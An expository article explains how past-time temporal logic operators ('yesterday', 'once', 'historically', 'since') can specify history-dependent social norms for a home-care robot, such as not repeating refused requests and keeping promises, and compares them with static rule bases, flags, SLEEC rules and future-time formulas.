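# Past-time temporal operators for social norms that depend on what has already happened

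## Norms that depend on the past and the operators that express them

Past-time temporal operators are symbols of formal logic for statements about what has already happened. A designer can use them to write "the guest has paid at some point" or "the door has stayed shut since the nurse left" as a short formula, and a program can check whether it is true at a given moment. Philosophers first developed such operators to study time and tense, and computer scientists use them to state what a program or robot must and must not do. The operators suit social rules under which the same action can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what happened before.

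The designers of a robot that helps an elderly man in his home might give it two norms. The robot must not repeat a request that the man has refused unless he reopens the subject, and it must keep its promises unless he releases it from them.

Under a history-dependent norm, the verdict on an action can differ between two situations that look the same now but had different pasts. Suppose it is seven in the evening and the man is in his armchair, with his walking shoes by the door. If nobody has mentioned a walk today, the robot may ask whether he would like one. If he turned the walk down at six and has not mentioned it since, the robot may not ask. If he turned it down at six but said half an hour later that some air might do him good after all, the robot may ask again. The room looks the same in all three cases. The promise norm is also history-dependent. A robot with a low battery can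 sensibly go upstairs to charge for two hours, but not if it promised at lunch to bring the man his pills at half past seven, unless he has since said that his daughter will bring them.

### Steps, propositions and traces

Stating such a norm exactly requires an exact record of the past, built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. For a mobile robot, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the example "The robot is in the lab"; the set of true propositions changes as the robot moves. A proposition can also stand for an event. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) allows propositions for both facts about the current state and events that belong to one of the robot's skills, provided the designer specifies what each proposition means. Social norms need propositions for states, such as "The man is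 in his armchair", which may stay true for hours, and for events, such as *refuse*, which is true only at the step in which he refuses.

The designer divides time into steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A trace lists the events that occur and the facts that hold at each step so far. If AP is the set of all atomic propositions, a trace is a sequence σ = σ₀ σ₁ … σₙ in which every σₜ is a subset of AP. A proposition is true at step t if it belongs to σₜ and false otherwise.

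*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out that the operators describe the order of steps in a trace and do not by themselves measure seconds. A formula with "once" therefore treats a refusal from a minute ago and a refusal from last March alike. The designer chooses how long a step lasts. In the discrete-time mode of the monitoring tool Reelay, as Ulus explains in *Reelay* (2026), steps follow one another at a regular tick and a message's place in the sequence serves as its timestamp. A designer could also start a new step whenever something happens. This choice matters because two events within one step have no order between them.

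### What each operator means

Formulas combine propositions with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). An if-then formula is false only where its first part is true and its second part is false, so a rule of the form "if the robot asks, then …" is true at every step where the robot does not ask. The notation σ, t ⊨ φ means the formula φ is true at step t of the trace σ. Temporal operators let the truth of a formula at step t depend on other steps.

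The past-time operators are often called "yesterday" or "previously" (Y), "once" (O), "historically" (H) and "since" (S). Their truth conditions below agree with those in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026).

| Formula | In English | True at step t when | Social example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y φ | at the previous step, φ | t > 0 and φ is true at step t − 1 | Y greet: a visitor greeted the robot one step ago, so a reply is due |
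| O φ | at some step up to now, φ | φ is true at some step j with 0 ≤ j ≤ t | O introduced: the robot has already told the visitor its name |
| H φ | at every step up to now, φ | φ is true at every step j with 0 ≤ j ≤ t | H ¬invited: nobody has ever invited the robot into the bedroom |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at some step j with 0 ≤ j ≤ t, and φ is true at every step k with j < k ≤ t | ¬withdrawn S invited: someone invited the robot in and has not withdrawn the invitation since |

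Only Y and S are basic. O φ abbreviates true S φ, because "true" holds at every step and so adds no condition. H φ abbreviates ¬O¬φ, because φ has always held if it has never failed. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) uses the same two abbreviations. Notation varies between works, and Ulus writes P where Aiba, Waga and colleagues write O in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025).

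At step 0 there is no previous step, so Y φ is false there whatever φ is. Where a designer puts the negation therefore matters, because at step 0 ¬Y φ is true and Y ¬φ is false, though the two agree at every later step. A norm that permits a request only when "Y ¬(a refusal stands)" holds would forbid the robot to ask anything at step 0, before anyone has had a chance to refuse.

The operator S can be defined to include or exclude the current step. In the table, the step j may be t itself, so φ S ψ is true as soon as ψ is. Computer scientists usually use this reflexive reading. Philosophers more often use a strict one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* also defines. It requires ψ to have been true at an earlier step, and φ at every step strictly between that one and now. On the reflexive reading, a promise is pending from the step at which the robot makes it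 and stops being pending at the step at which the robot keeps it. On the strict reading, both changes come one step later. Every formula from here on uses the reflexive reading, which can still express the strict one, since Y(φ S ψ) has exactly the truth condition of the strict "since".

The future-time operators are close to a mirror image:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
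- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.
- φ R ψ ("φ releases ψ"): ψ is true up to and including the first step where φ is true, or forever if φ never is.

Unlike R, U requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If nobody ever invites the robot into the bedroom and it never goes in, ¬enter U invited is false, but invited R ¬enter is true. A designer who wants only to keep the robot out until it has an invitation should therefore use the formula with R.

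Linear temporal logic (LTL) is propositional logic with the future-time operators, and LTL with past adds the past-time ones. A pure-past formula has only past-time operators, so the trace so far determines whether it holds at the current step, and later events cannot change that.

Operators can be nested, and we read a nested formula by moving in turn to the steps each operator refers to. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) describe a browser game they built around this skill. The player switches four runes on or off, turn by turn, and can cast a spell only when its formula is true. With the runes renamed a, b, c and d, one spell's condition is YYc ∧ O(a ∧ b) ∧ d, which means that c was true two steps ago, a and b were true together at some step so far, and d is true now. If a and b are true at step 0, c at step 1, and d at steps 2 and 3, the formula is true at step 3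 but false at step 2, because c was not yet true at step 0.

### The refusal norm as a formula

Let *ask*, *refuse* and *reopen* all concern one particular request, the evening walk. *Ask* is true at a step where the robot proposes the walk, *refuse* where the man declines it, and *reopen* where he brings it up again. The norm is then:

G(ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse))

The part ¬reopen S refuse is true when the man has refused and has not reopened the subject since, that is, when a refusal stands. The operator Y applies this condition to the previous step. The whole formula means that at every step from now on, if the robot asks, then no refusal was standing at the previous step.

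The formula needs Y because the robot's question and the man's answer may fall within the same step. Without it, a step that contained both *ask* and *refuse* would be a violation, even though the robot had asked in good faith, before the man first refused. But if the man reopens the subject and the robot asks within the same step, the question still violates the formula, because the refusal was in force one step earlier. The robot has to wait for the next step, which is a minor delay if steps are short.

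In this five-step trace, the robot proposes the walk, the man refuses, the robot proposes it again, the man brings it up himself, and the robot proposes it a third time.

| Step | True propositions | ¬reopen S refuse | Y(¬reopen S refuse) | ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ask | false | false | true |
| 1 | refuse | true | false | true |
| 2 | ask | true | true | **false** |
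| 3 | reopen | false | true | true |
| 4 | ask | false | false | true |

The third column becomes true at step 1, when the man refuses, stays true at step 2, when he does not reopen the subject, and turns false at step 3, when he does. The fourth column is the third moved down by one row, with "false" at the top because step 0 has no predecessor. In the last column, only rows with an *ask* can fail. The question at step 0 passes because no refusal came before it, the question at step 2 fails, and the question at step 4 passes because the man reopened the subject at step 3. Steps 0, 2 and 4 contain the same propositions, but only step 2 violates the norm.

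The whole formula, including G, is false at step 0 because of the breach at step 2. It is true at step 3 because G covers only that step and later ones. A designer who wants to know at each step whether the robot has kept the norm so far can replace G with H and evaluate the formula at the latest step. The result is false from step 2 on. Each entry in the table can be computed from its own row and the row above, so a monitor (a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a formula holds now) does not need to store the whole trace.

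Engineers write formulas of almost the same form for machines. Aiba and colleagues discuss the requirement that a system never send an unrequested response, such as a network device's acknowledgement of a message that never arrived. One candidate they consider is G(resp → Y(¬resp S req)), which allows a response only if, at the previous step, there had been a request with no response since. The refusal norm puts a ¬ before the same combination of Y and S, because a standing refusal rules out a question, whereas an open request permits a response.

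### The pending promise

For promises, let *promised* be true at the step where the robot promises to bring the pills at half past seven, *kept* where it brings them, and *released* where the man lets it off. The promise is pending when this formula is true:

pending = ¬(kept ∨ released) S promised

Negation binds more tightly than S, as it does in Reelay's notation, so the formula groups as (¬(kept ∨ released)) S promised. It means that the robot has made the promise and since then has neither kept it nor been released from it. If the robot promises at step 0 and brings the pills at step 3, *pending* is true at steps 0, 1 and 2 and false at step 3. If the man releases the robot at step 2, *pending* becomes false at that step.

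*Pending* is a condition and not yet a norm, because it doesn't specify what the robot must do while the promise is outstanding. The robot certainly has to bring the pills eventually, and it may also have to avoid anything that would make keeping the promise impossible, such as charging for two hours.

Because S puts no condition on φ at the step where ψ is true, simultaneous events can give surprising results. If the robot says "I'll bring your pills" and the man answers "No need" within one step, *promised* and *released are* both true at that step. *Pending* is then true at that step and every later one until the robot keeps the promise or the man releases the robot again. Similarly, if *refuse* and *reopen* share a step in the refusal formula, the refusal stands, which is tolerable because the robot errs towards silence. With promises, the robot stays bound to do something the man has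 already declined. Designers can avoid this by using shorter steps or treating the case explicitly.

Each proposition must also stand for one particular promise. If *promised* covered every promise the robot makes, two promises followed by one *kept* would leave nothing pending. Aiba and colleagues show that one response satisfies several requests in some cases but not in others: one visit from a waiter answers every call the table has made, but a vending machine that has taken two coins must dispense two items. Promises, like the coins, usually have to be fulfilled separately.

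### Where the operators come from

The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced tense logic in the early 1950s, with operators for "it was the case", "it has always been the case" and their two counterparts for the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom largely drove the work. Prior also held that tensed language can express things that tenseless language cannot, such as the relief in "Thank goodness, that's over!" Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and proved that on a continuous line of time these two can define every temporal operator that first-order logic can define. Amir Pnueli brought the subject into computer science in 1977, when he proposed LTL as a way to reason about the runs of a program. His language had operators only for the future. *The Glory of the Past* (Lichtenstein,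 Pnueli and Zuck, 1985) restored the past operators, and *More Past Glories* (Reynolds, 2000) continued the case for their advantages in computer science. They needed defending because logicians had long known that past-time operators add no expressive power to linear temporal logics, as *Once and For All* (Kupferman and Pnueli, 1995) recalls. Ulus adds that this classical result assumes a verdict at step 0, whereas a monitor gives a new verdict at every step.

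## Deciding whether a norm needs history: comparison with static rules

A static rule base is a set of if-then rules whose conditions mention only the current situation. It needs no memory and is easier to write than temporal formulas, so a designer should first check whether a norm needs history.

A norm needs history if two traces can end in steps with exactly the same propositions, yet the norm permits an action after one trace and forbids it after the other. No static rule base can state such a norm. Every condition in the rule base has the same truth value at the end of both traces, so the rules give the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

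Conversely, if there is no such pair, the current situation alone determines the verdict. A finite list of propositions allows only finitely many situations, so the designer could in principle write one rule for each.

| Norm | One history | Another history | The situation now | Needs history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock before entering | The robot knocked a moment ago | The robot came straight to the door | The robot is at a closed door | Yes: it may enter only after the first history |
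| Bring coffee only to someone who is waiting for it | The guest asked for coffee | The guest never asked | The guest is reading and the robot holds a full cup | Yes: it may serve only after the first history |
| Keep a metre away from people | Any | Any | The robot is 60 cm from the guest | No: the distance settles it |
| Keep the curtains closed while the man is undressed | Any | Any | The man is undressed | No: his state of dress settles it |

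If every entry needs a new knock, the first norm is H(enter → Y(¬enter S knock)). *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula of the same form for a passenger who must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. The coffee norm adapts an example from *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996).

A small change to a norm can change whether it needs history. "Keep a metre away unless the person has asked for help standing up" needs history, because the request may have come several steps ago. The need for history also depends on which propositions the designer has chosen. If they include "the passenger is holding a valid ticket", the bus norm becomes static, because the ticket records the purchase and an inspector can check it now. A "do not disturb" sign on a hotel door works in the same way. But nothing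 in the old man's living room shows that he turned down a walk at six, so a norm that depends on his refusal needs history.

### Flags as hand-made memory

A defender of static rules can reply that the designer should put the missing record inside the robot. With a flag called *refused* in the current state, the two histories no longer end in the same situation, and the static rule "if *refused*, do not ask" gives the right verdict. This is correct, and Bacchus and colleagues grant the general point that a rich enough state can encode any history that matters. But somebody has to write the rules that keep the flag up to date. For the refusal norm, the designer has to decide:

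- what value the flag has at the start;
- which events set it;
- which events clear it;
- what happens if a setting event and a clearing event fall within one step;
- whether the rule about asking reads the flag before or after that step's update.

The last two points are easy to overlook. If the robot updates the flag first, a question and its first refusal within one step count as a breach. The Y in the refusal formula prevents this.

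The work grows with the number of norms. A norm against mentioning the refusal to the man's daughter might end when he raises the matter with her himself, so it needs a second flag with a different clearing rule. If the designer later decides that a doctor's advice to walk daily also reopens the subject, they must find every flag it should clear. Anyone auditing the robot must likewise find every rule that sets or clears *refused* and work out their combined effect, because the flag's meaning is not clear from its name.

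The instructions for updating hand-made memory can be kept together instead of scattered. In *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021) put the instructions for creating and updating records inside each norm. In the main example, a driver who enters Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay six euros within 24 hours. Each entry creates a separate record with a debtor and a deadline. The record is marked as fulfilled if the driver pays, and as violated if the deadline passes first. Fornara et al. chose this design partly because they consider temporal logics such as LTL poorly suited to computing how obligations change over time. Their records also hold names, sums of money and clock times, which neither a true-or-false flag nor a propositional past formula can hold. The designer still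 has to write the update instructions correctly for each norm.

### Deriving the flag from a formula

Bacchus and his colleagues found a way to generate the flags automatically in Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The usual methods for computing the best behaviour rely on this assumption. It fails when delivering coffee is rewarded only if somebody has requested it. Bacchus and his colleagues observed that it is often hard to design a state by hand that holds the right amount of history, so they let the designer attach the reward to a past formula, and an algorithm adds the necessary history to the state. For example, the formula deliver ∧ Y(¬deliver S request) rewards only the first delivery after a request.

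The method depends on an equivalence that splits "since" into a part about now and a part about the previous step:

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ))

"φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was already true one step ago. The robot therefore needs to remember only whether "φ since ψ" was true at the previous step.

The same researchers turned this into a simple recipe in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997). List every part of the formula whose main operator is temporal, put Y in front of each part that does not already begin with it, and store the truth value of each result in a variable. The refusal norm, ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse), has two such parts. One is ¬reopen S refuse, and the other is the same expression with Y in front. The recipe therefore yields a single variable, r, which stands for Y(¬reopen S refuse):

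- r is false at step 0;
- r at the next step = refuse ∨ (¬reopen ∧ r);
- the robot may ask only if r is false.

These lines settle all five of the designer's decisions. The flag starts as false because Y is false at step 0. A refusal sets it and a reopening clears it, and the refusal takes precedence if both happen in one step. The rule about asking uses the flag's value from before the current step's events. On the earlier five-step trace, r matches the column for Y(¬reopen S refuse).

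Bacchus and colleagues show that, if the variables start with the right values, each one is true exactly when its formula is true of the history so far. An auditor can therefore read the formula instead of working out what the variable means from its update rules. There are at most as many variables as temporal operators in the formulas, which limits the size of the monitor state.

The 1996 algorithm can produce fewer states than the 1997 recipe because it adds history only to the situations that need it. For the formula Q ∧ YYP, with P and Q as the only propositions, the 1996 algorithm expands four situations to twelve. The 1997 recipe adds two variables to every situation, which makes sixteen.

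With the formula, the running robot still has a flag, r, which it uses just as it would use a careful programmer's *refused*. The designer gains a shorter specification with a definite meaning. This gain is modest for a norm with one setting event and one clearing event, and larger when operators are nested. One example in the 1997 paper, O(p S (q ∨ Y r)), where r is an ordinary proposition, needs three variables whose updates depend on one another, and few people would get them right by hand at the first attempt. Neither paper reports a test of whether designers make fewer mistakes with formulas than with flags.

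### Counting: what flags can do and these formulas cannot

Suppose the robot must remind a visiting nurse to check the man's blood pressure on every second visit. A flag that starts as false and changes value at each visit is enough to track which visits need a reminder, but no formula built from Y, O, H and S can identify them.

To see why, consider a trace in which the nurse visits at every step and nothing else happens, so every proposition has a constant truth value. If φ has stopped changing, Y φ stops changing one step later. If φ and ψ have both stopped changing, so has φ S ψ, because by the equivalence above it is true if ψ is true, false if both are false, and otherwise the same as one step earlier. The connectives cannot introduce changes, and O and H are abbreviations that use S. Every past formula therefore settles on one value after finitely many steps, whereas whether the visit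 is even-numbered changes at every step.

De Giacomo and colleagues state that pure-past formulas define exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of finite traces that we can describe by combining single steps with "or", "not" and "followed by", without using the Kleene star ("repeated any number of times"). Adding future operators does not let us define any more languages, because LTL with both "since" and "until" also defines exactly the star-free languages (*Unique Hard Attention*, 2025).

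Few social norms are likely to run into this limit. Turn-taking does not, because the two people's turns are different events. "Do not choose the music again until the man has chosen" needs only to know whether he has chosen since the robot last did. Even the nurse's reminder has a close substitute, if the trace also records each reminder:

remind → Y(¬visit S (visit ∧ ¬remind))

This permits a reminder only if there was none at the nurse's previous visit. If the robot must also give a reminder whenever this condition holds, the reminders come at visits 2, 4, 6 and so on. The substitute differs from the counting rule only after a mistake. If the robot misses the reminder at visit 4, the nurse has to wait until visit 6 under the counting rule. Under the substitute, the robot must give the reminder at visit 5, which is probably what the designer wanted.

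A designer who does need to count can use pure-past linear dynamic logic, which De Giacomo and colleagues describe alongside the simpler logic. Its formula ⟪ρ⟫φ means that we can walk backwards from the current step along a stretch of the trace that matches the regular expression ρ and arrive at a step where φ is true. Regular expressions include the star, so the designer can describe an even number of visits:

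⟪(¬visit + visit; ¬visit\*; visit)\*⟫ start

Here "+" means "or", ";" means "followed by", and *start* is true only at step 0. The formula is true when the trace, apart from step 0, consists of steps without a visit and of visits that pair off. The walk reaches step 0 but does not check it. This logic defines exactly the regular languages. A finite set of true-or-false flags with fixed update rules can recognise the same languages, so there is no longer a gap between the two. The automatic construction of memory also carries over, and *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) applies it to rewards written in dynamic logic. Neither the logic nor the flags can represent a counter that can grow without limit.

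### SLEEC rules

Designers already write social norms for robots as rule bases. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are structured English rules that lawyers, philosophers and other experts draw up for a particular robot. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate them into classical propositional logic. Their main example comes from a nursing home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so. If the user is undressed, it should instead leave them closed and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them after all. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o*, *n* and *s* stand for the obligations to open the curtains, to leave them closed and to explain.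 The rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The robot senses the current values of *a*, *d* and *h*, and a standard solver computes what it must do. The translation treats asking, an event, in the same way as being dressed, a state. If the user asks at step 4 and the robot reaches the window at step 9, *a* is no longer true, so the formula imposes no obligation. Troquard and colleagues leave this to a separate planner, which must ensure that the curtains open at some later time. The planner must then store the request, and the rule does not cover a user who changes their mind in the meantime.

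An appendix to the same paper shows what can go wrong when memory is kept outside the rules. In a post office, each customer takes the next number at check-in. Ana has number 3, Bob has 4 and Luc, who is blind, has 5. Ana has agreed to give way to blind customers, so at turn 3 the program calls Luc and thanks Ana. The numbers are stored facts, and the program has no rule that changes them. Unless another component swaps Ana's number with Luc's, the program will call Luc again at turn 5 and never call Ana.

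Later versions of SLEEC add time. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for turning broad principles into requirements that engineers can check, with a home-care robot as the example. In its rule language, an event triggers a response within a time limit, and "unless" clauses give exceptions. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case the robot must not call during those four minutes. Such rules can express some history-dependent norms, since whether the robot may call now depends on what happened in the last few minutes.

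However, a time window is a poor substitute for "until he changes his mind". Tools that check SLEEC rules for conflicts found that this ban could block the call that another rule requires within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute as one repair. This removes the conflict, but the man's refusal then expires after a minute, whether or not he has changed his mind. With "since", the designer could keep the refusal in force until he withdraws it and make the smoke alarm an explicit exception.

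The "unless" conditions also refer only to measures that the robot reads at that moment, such as *humanAssents*. If the man agreed to something yesterday, code outside the rule determines whether the measure is still true today. Calinescu and colleagues list this among the open problems, because consent can last for days or weeks while a robot updates its sensor readings several times a second. Their process allows for internal state variables but does not prescribe how engineers should derive the rules for updating them.

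### Rule languages with a built-in notion of time

Other rule languages have persistence built in, so designers do not have to program it for each flag. In the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed, a property that can change over time is called a fluent. The designer states which events initiate a fluent and which terminate it, and general axioms keep it true in between. For the refusal norm, the designer states that *refuse* initiates *standing* and that *reopen* terminates it. *Standing* is still a flag with a setting rule and a clearing rule.

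The event calculus also represents clock time explicitly. Elakehal, Montali and Padget, in *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus*, use it to monitor organisations of software agents. One of their norms allows a participant to become a manager only after at least 1,500 time units as a team leader. Each case of a norm has its own record, marked pending, satisfied or violated, so two promises of the same kind would not be confused. But the designer needs a separate set of axioms for each type of norm to define how its records change state.

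deoTEL, which Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions to answer set programming, a form of rule-based programming that handles defaults and exceptions well. Its temporal operators look only forwards. To carry an obligation from one step to the next, it uses a special proposition called a repeater. While the repeater is true, the obligation is in force, and the repeater stays true until a stopping condition occurs or another rule cancels it. A refusal could start a repeater that forbids asking and stops when the man reopens the subject. The repeater should start one step after the refusal, for the same reason that the refusal formula needs Y.

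deoTEL also stores the past in a flag, with one standard update rule for all repeaters. Unlike a bare past formula, it lets a designer cancel an obligation, as when the man releases the robot from a promise, or create a new obligation to make up for a broken one. It can also represent some cases in which the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. Because of this expressiveness, deciding whether a set of deoTEL norms is consistent takes, in the worst case, memory exponential in the size of the set. Soldà and colleagues identified a computationally easier fragment that covers all their examples, but had not yet implemented the language.

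Designers can also keep a rule base and write its conditions as past formulas. *Past-present temporal programs over finite traces* (Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues, 2023) studies programs in which the "if" part of a rule may use "previously" and "since", while the "then" part concerns only the present. In its gun example, the target dies if someone shoots and nobody has unloaded the gun since it was last loaded, a condition written as shoot ∧ (¬unload S load). The refusal norm has the same form, with the condition Y(¬reopen S refuse) and a ban on asking as the conclusion. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (2018) allows a broader class of rules, in which the conclusion may also refer to the future. A promise norm could then have a condition about what the robot has promised and a conclusion about what it must eventually do.

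## Choosing between a past formula and a future formula

A designer can write a norm that depends on history as either a past formula or a future formula. A past formula starts from an action and specifies which earlier events permit or forbid it. A future formula starts from those events and limits what the robot may do afterwards. Either works for the refusal norm, but for some norms one formula is far longer than the other.

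### Equal power at the start of a trace

*On the Temporal Analysis of Fairness* (Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues, 1980) completed a result that began with Kamp's 1968 thesis on "since" and "until". If time has a first step and we evaluate every formula there, future operators alone can express as much as past and future operators together. For every formula φ of LTL with past, there is a formula ψ with only future operators such that, for every trace σ, we have σ, 0 ⊨ φ exactly when σ, 0 ⊨ ψ. Logicians call such formulas initially equivalent.

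The restriction to step 0 matters because the whole trace lies ahead of that step, so a future formula evaluated there can refer to anything that a past operator could refer to from step 9. A future formula evaluated at step 5 cannot refer to steps 0 to 4. If two traces differ only in whether the man refused at step 1, then at step 5 O refuse is true in one and false in the other, but every future formula has the same value in both.

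Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, illustrate this with a pair of formulas that we can read as rules about waiting for a reply:

- quiet U answer
- F(answer ∧ H(quiet ∨ answer))

At step 0, both formulas mean that the man answers at some point and the robot stays quiet until he does. At step 5, the first formula concerns only step 5 onwards, while the second also requires that, at each of steps 0 to 4, the robot was quiet or the man was answering.

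A designer who relies on initial equivalence also has to translate the norm as a whole, because replacing one part with an initially equivalent formula can change what the norm permits. In the refusal norm, G(ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse)), the subformula Y(¬reopen S refuse) is false at step 0 of every trace, as every Y formula is, so it is initially equivalent to "false". But replacing it with "false" turns the norm into G(ask → ¬false), which permits every question.

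*New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) suggests that the theorem is a reason why most programs that turn LTL formulas into automata accept only future operators, and supplies translations that accept both kinds. The planning methods in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) also handle both, covering goals built from future formulas and goals built from pure-past ones. Past operators do not make it harder in principle to verify that a system satisfies a formula. Markey (2004) quotes the saying that "past is for free", though Laroussinie and colleagues point out that the algorithms are harder to program.

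### The refusal norm: a translation of the same length

The future version of the refusal norm is:

G(refuse → X(reopen R ¬ask))

Whenever the man refuses, the robot does not ask from the next step up to and including the first step at which he reopens the subject. If he never reopens it, the robot never asks again. The two versions agree on every infinite trace, even when events share a step.

If we count each proposition, connective and operator as one symbol, the past version has nine and the future version has eight. But a breach appears at different steps in the two versions. The table shows the truth value of the part inside G on the five-step trace from earlier, with no further events after step 4.

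| Step | True propositions | ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse) | refuse → X(reopen R ¬ask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ask | true | true |
| 1 | refuse | true | **false** |
| 2 | ask | **false** | true |
| 3 | reopen | true | true |
| 4 | ask | true | true |

The past version fails at step 2, when the robot asks again. The future version fails at step 1, when the man refuses, although the robot has done nothing wrong yet and can still comply. To check at step 2 whether the robot may ask, a program can evaluate the past condition directly, but with the future version it has to carry the obligation forward from step 1.

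If the trace can end, the future version also needs a change that the past version does not. Under the usual definition, X φ is false at the last step of a finite trace because there is no next step, so the formula is violated if the man's refusal is the last event of the day. Replacing X with the "weak next" operator fixes this, because weak next φ is true at the last step whatever φ is.

### The invitation norm: an extra clause

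Suppose the robot may enter the bedroom only if someone has invited it in since it was last told to leave. The past formula is:

G(enter → Y(¬leave S invite))

One future clause is not enough. The translation has two, and the robot must satisfy both:

- invite R ¬enter
- G((leave ∧ ¬invite) → X(invite R ¬enter))

The first clause keeps the robot out from step 0 until the first invitation. The second keeps it out after each instruction to leave, until somebody invites it again. A designer who thinks about events and their consequences can easily forget the first clause, because no event triggers it. Without that clause, the robot could enter before anyone had said anything. The refusal norm has no such clause because the robot may ask until someone refuses.

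The condition ¬invite in the second clause covers a step that contains both an instruction to leave and an invitation. In the past formula, S does not require ¬leave at the step of the invitation, so the invitation remains in effect. Without ¬invite, the future version would keep the robot out, which may well be the better norm but differs from the past formula. The past formula has eight symbols, and the two future clauses, joined by ∧, have sixteen.

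### Matching the first visitor: exponential growth

Doubling the length of a formula is a small price. To find a large one, take a norm about precedent: the robot must treat anyone who matches the first visitor on n features as it treated the first visitor. Let one visitor arrive at each step. The propositions p₁ to pₙ record the visitor's features, such as being an adult or wearing a badge, and p₀ records whether the robot offered tea. We can write *start* for ¬Y true, which holds only at step 0. The past formula is then:

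G(((p₁ ↔ O(start ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(start ∧ pₙ))) → (p₀ ↔ O(start ∧ p₀)))

Here ↔ means "has the same truth value as", and O(start ∧ p₁) is true exactly when the first visitor had feature 1. Each further feature adds nine symbols, so a formula for n features has 9(n + 1) symbols, or 99 for ten features.

A future formula cannot refer back to the first visitor, so the obvious translation has a separate clause for each kind of first visitor and each treatment. For example, if the first visitor was an adult with a badge and got tea, then every later adult with a badge gets tea. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of visitor, so two treatments give 2,048 clauses and about 115,000 symbols in total.

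No translation can avoid exponential growth, as Markey (2003), in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct*, showed. The proof, which also appears in the joint work with Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that χ is a future formula that is initially equivalent to the past formula.
2. At step 7, χ depends only on step 7 and what follows. It therefore treats the visitor at step 7 as the first one.
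3. Gχ applies χ at every step. It means that the robot must treat *any* two visitors alike if they match on the n features. Yet Gχ is only one symbol longer than χ.
4. A program that checks this stronger norm must remember, for each of the 2ⁿ kinds of visitor, how the robot has treated that kind. It needs at least on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ different memory states.
5. A formula with m symbols needs at most exponentially many memory states in m. So the length of Gχ, and with it the length of χ, must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

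Ten features give 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. The argument does not work for the past formula, because O(start ∧ p₁) refers to step 0 at whichever step we evaluate it, so adding G in front does not change its meaning.

Few household norms compare the present with so many facts about one earlier moment. A designer whose software accepts only future formulas can still keep the formula short by using the flags from the previous section. In this example, the flags are eleven stored propositions that record the first visitor's features and treatment.

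The stronger norm in the proof, that the robot must treat alike any two visitors who match, is arguably the more natural idea of fairness. Even with past operators, every LTL formula that expresses it has a length of at least the order of 2ⁿ. Laroussinie and colleagues get a short formula by adding one more operator, N ("from now on"), which discards everything before the current step. If ψ is the formula about the first visitor, GNψ applies ψ to each visitor in turn as if that visitor were the first. With N, however, verification needs memory exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, whereas polynomial memory is enough without it.

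Their simpler example for N is an alarm with a reset button. After a reset, only problems since that reset should justify the alarm. They write this as G(reset → NG(alarm → O problem)). A designer can also write it without N, as G((alarm ∧ O reset) → (¬reset S problem)). Social norms with a reset event, such as the man reopening the subject, have this simpler form without N.

### Finite traces: either kind can be shorter

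These results might suggest that past formulas are never much longer than future ones. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, showed that this is wrong for traces that end. On such traces, a future formula is judged at the first step and a pure-past formula at the last, and the two kinds can express the same properties. Two properties separate them by length:

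| Property of the whole trace | Pure-past formula | Future formula |
|---|---|---|
| Some later visitor matches the first one on every feature | grows linearly | grows exponentially |
| Some earlier visitor matches the last one on every feature | grows exponentially | grows linearly |

The second row follows from the first if we read traces backwards. Reversal turns Y into X and S into U without changing a formula's length, so a short past formula for the second property would become a short future formula for the first, and no such formula exists.

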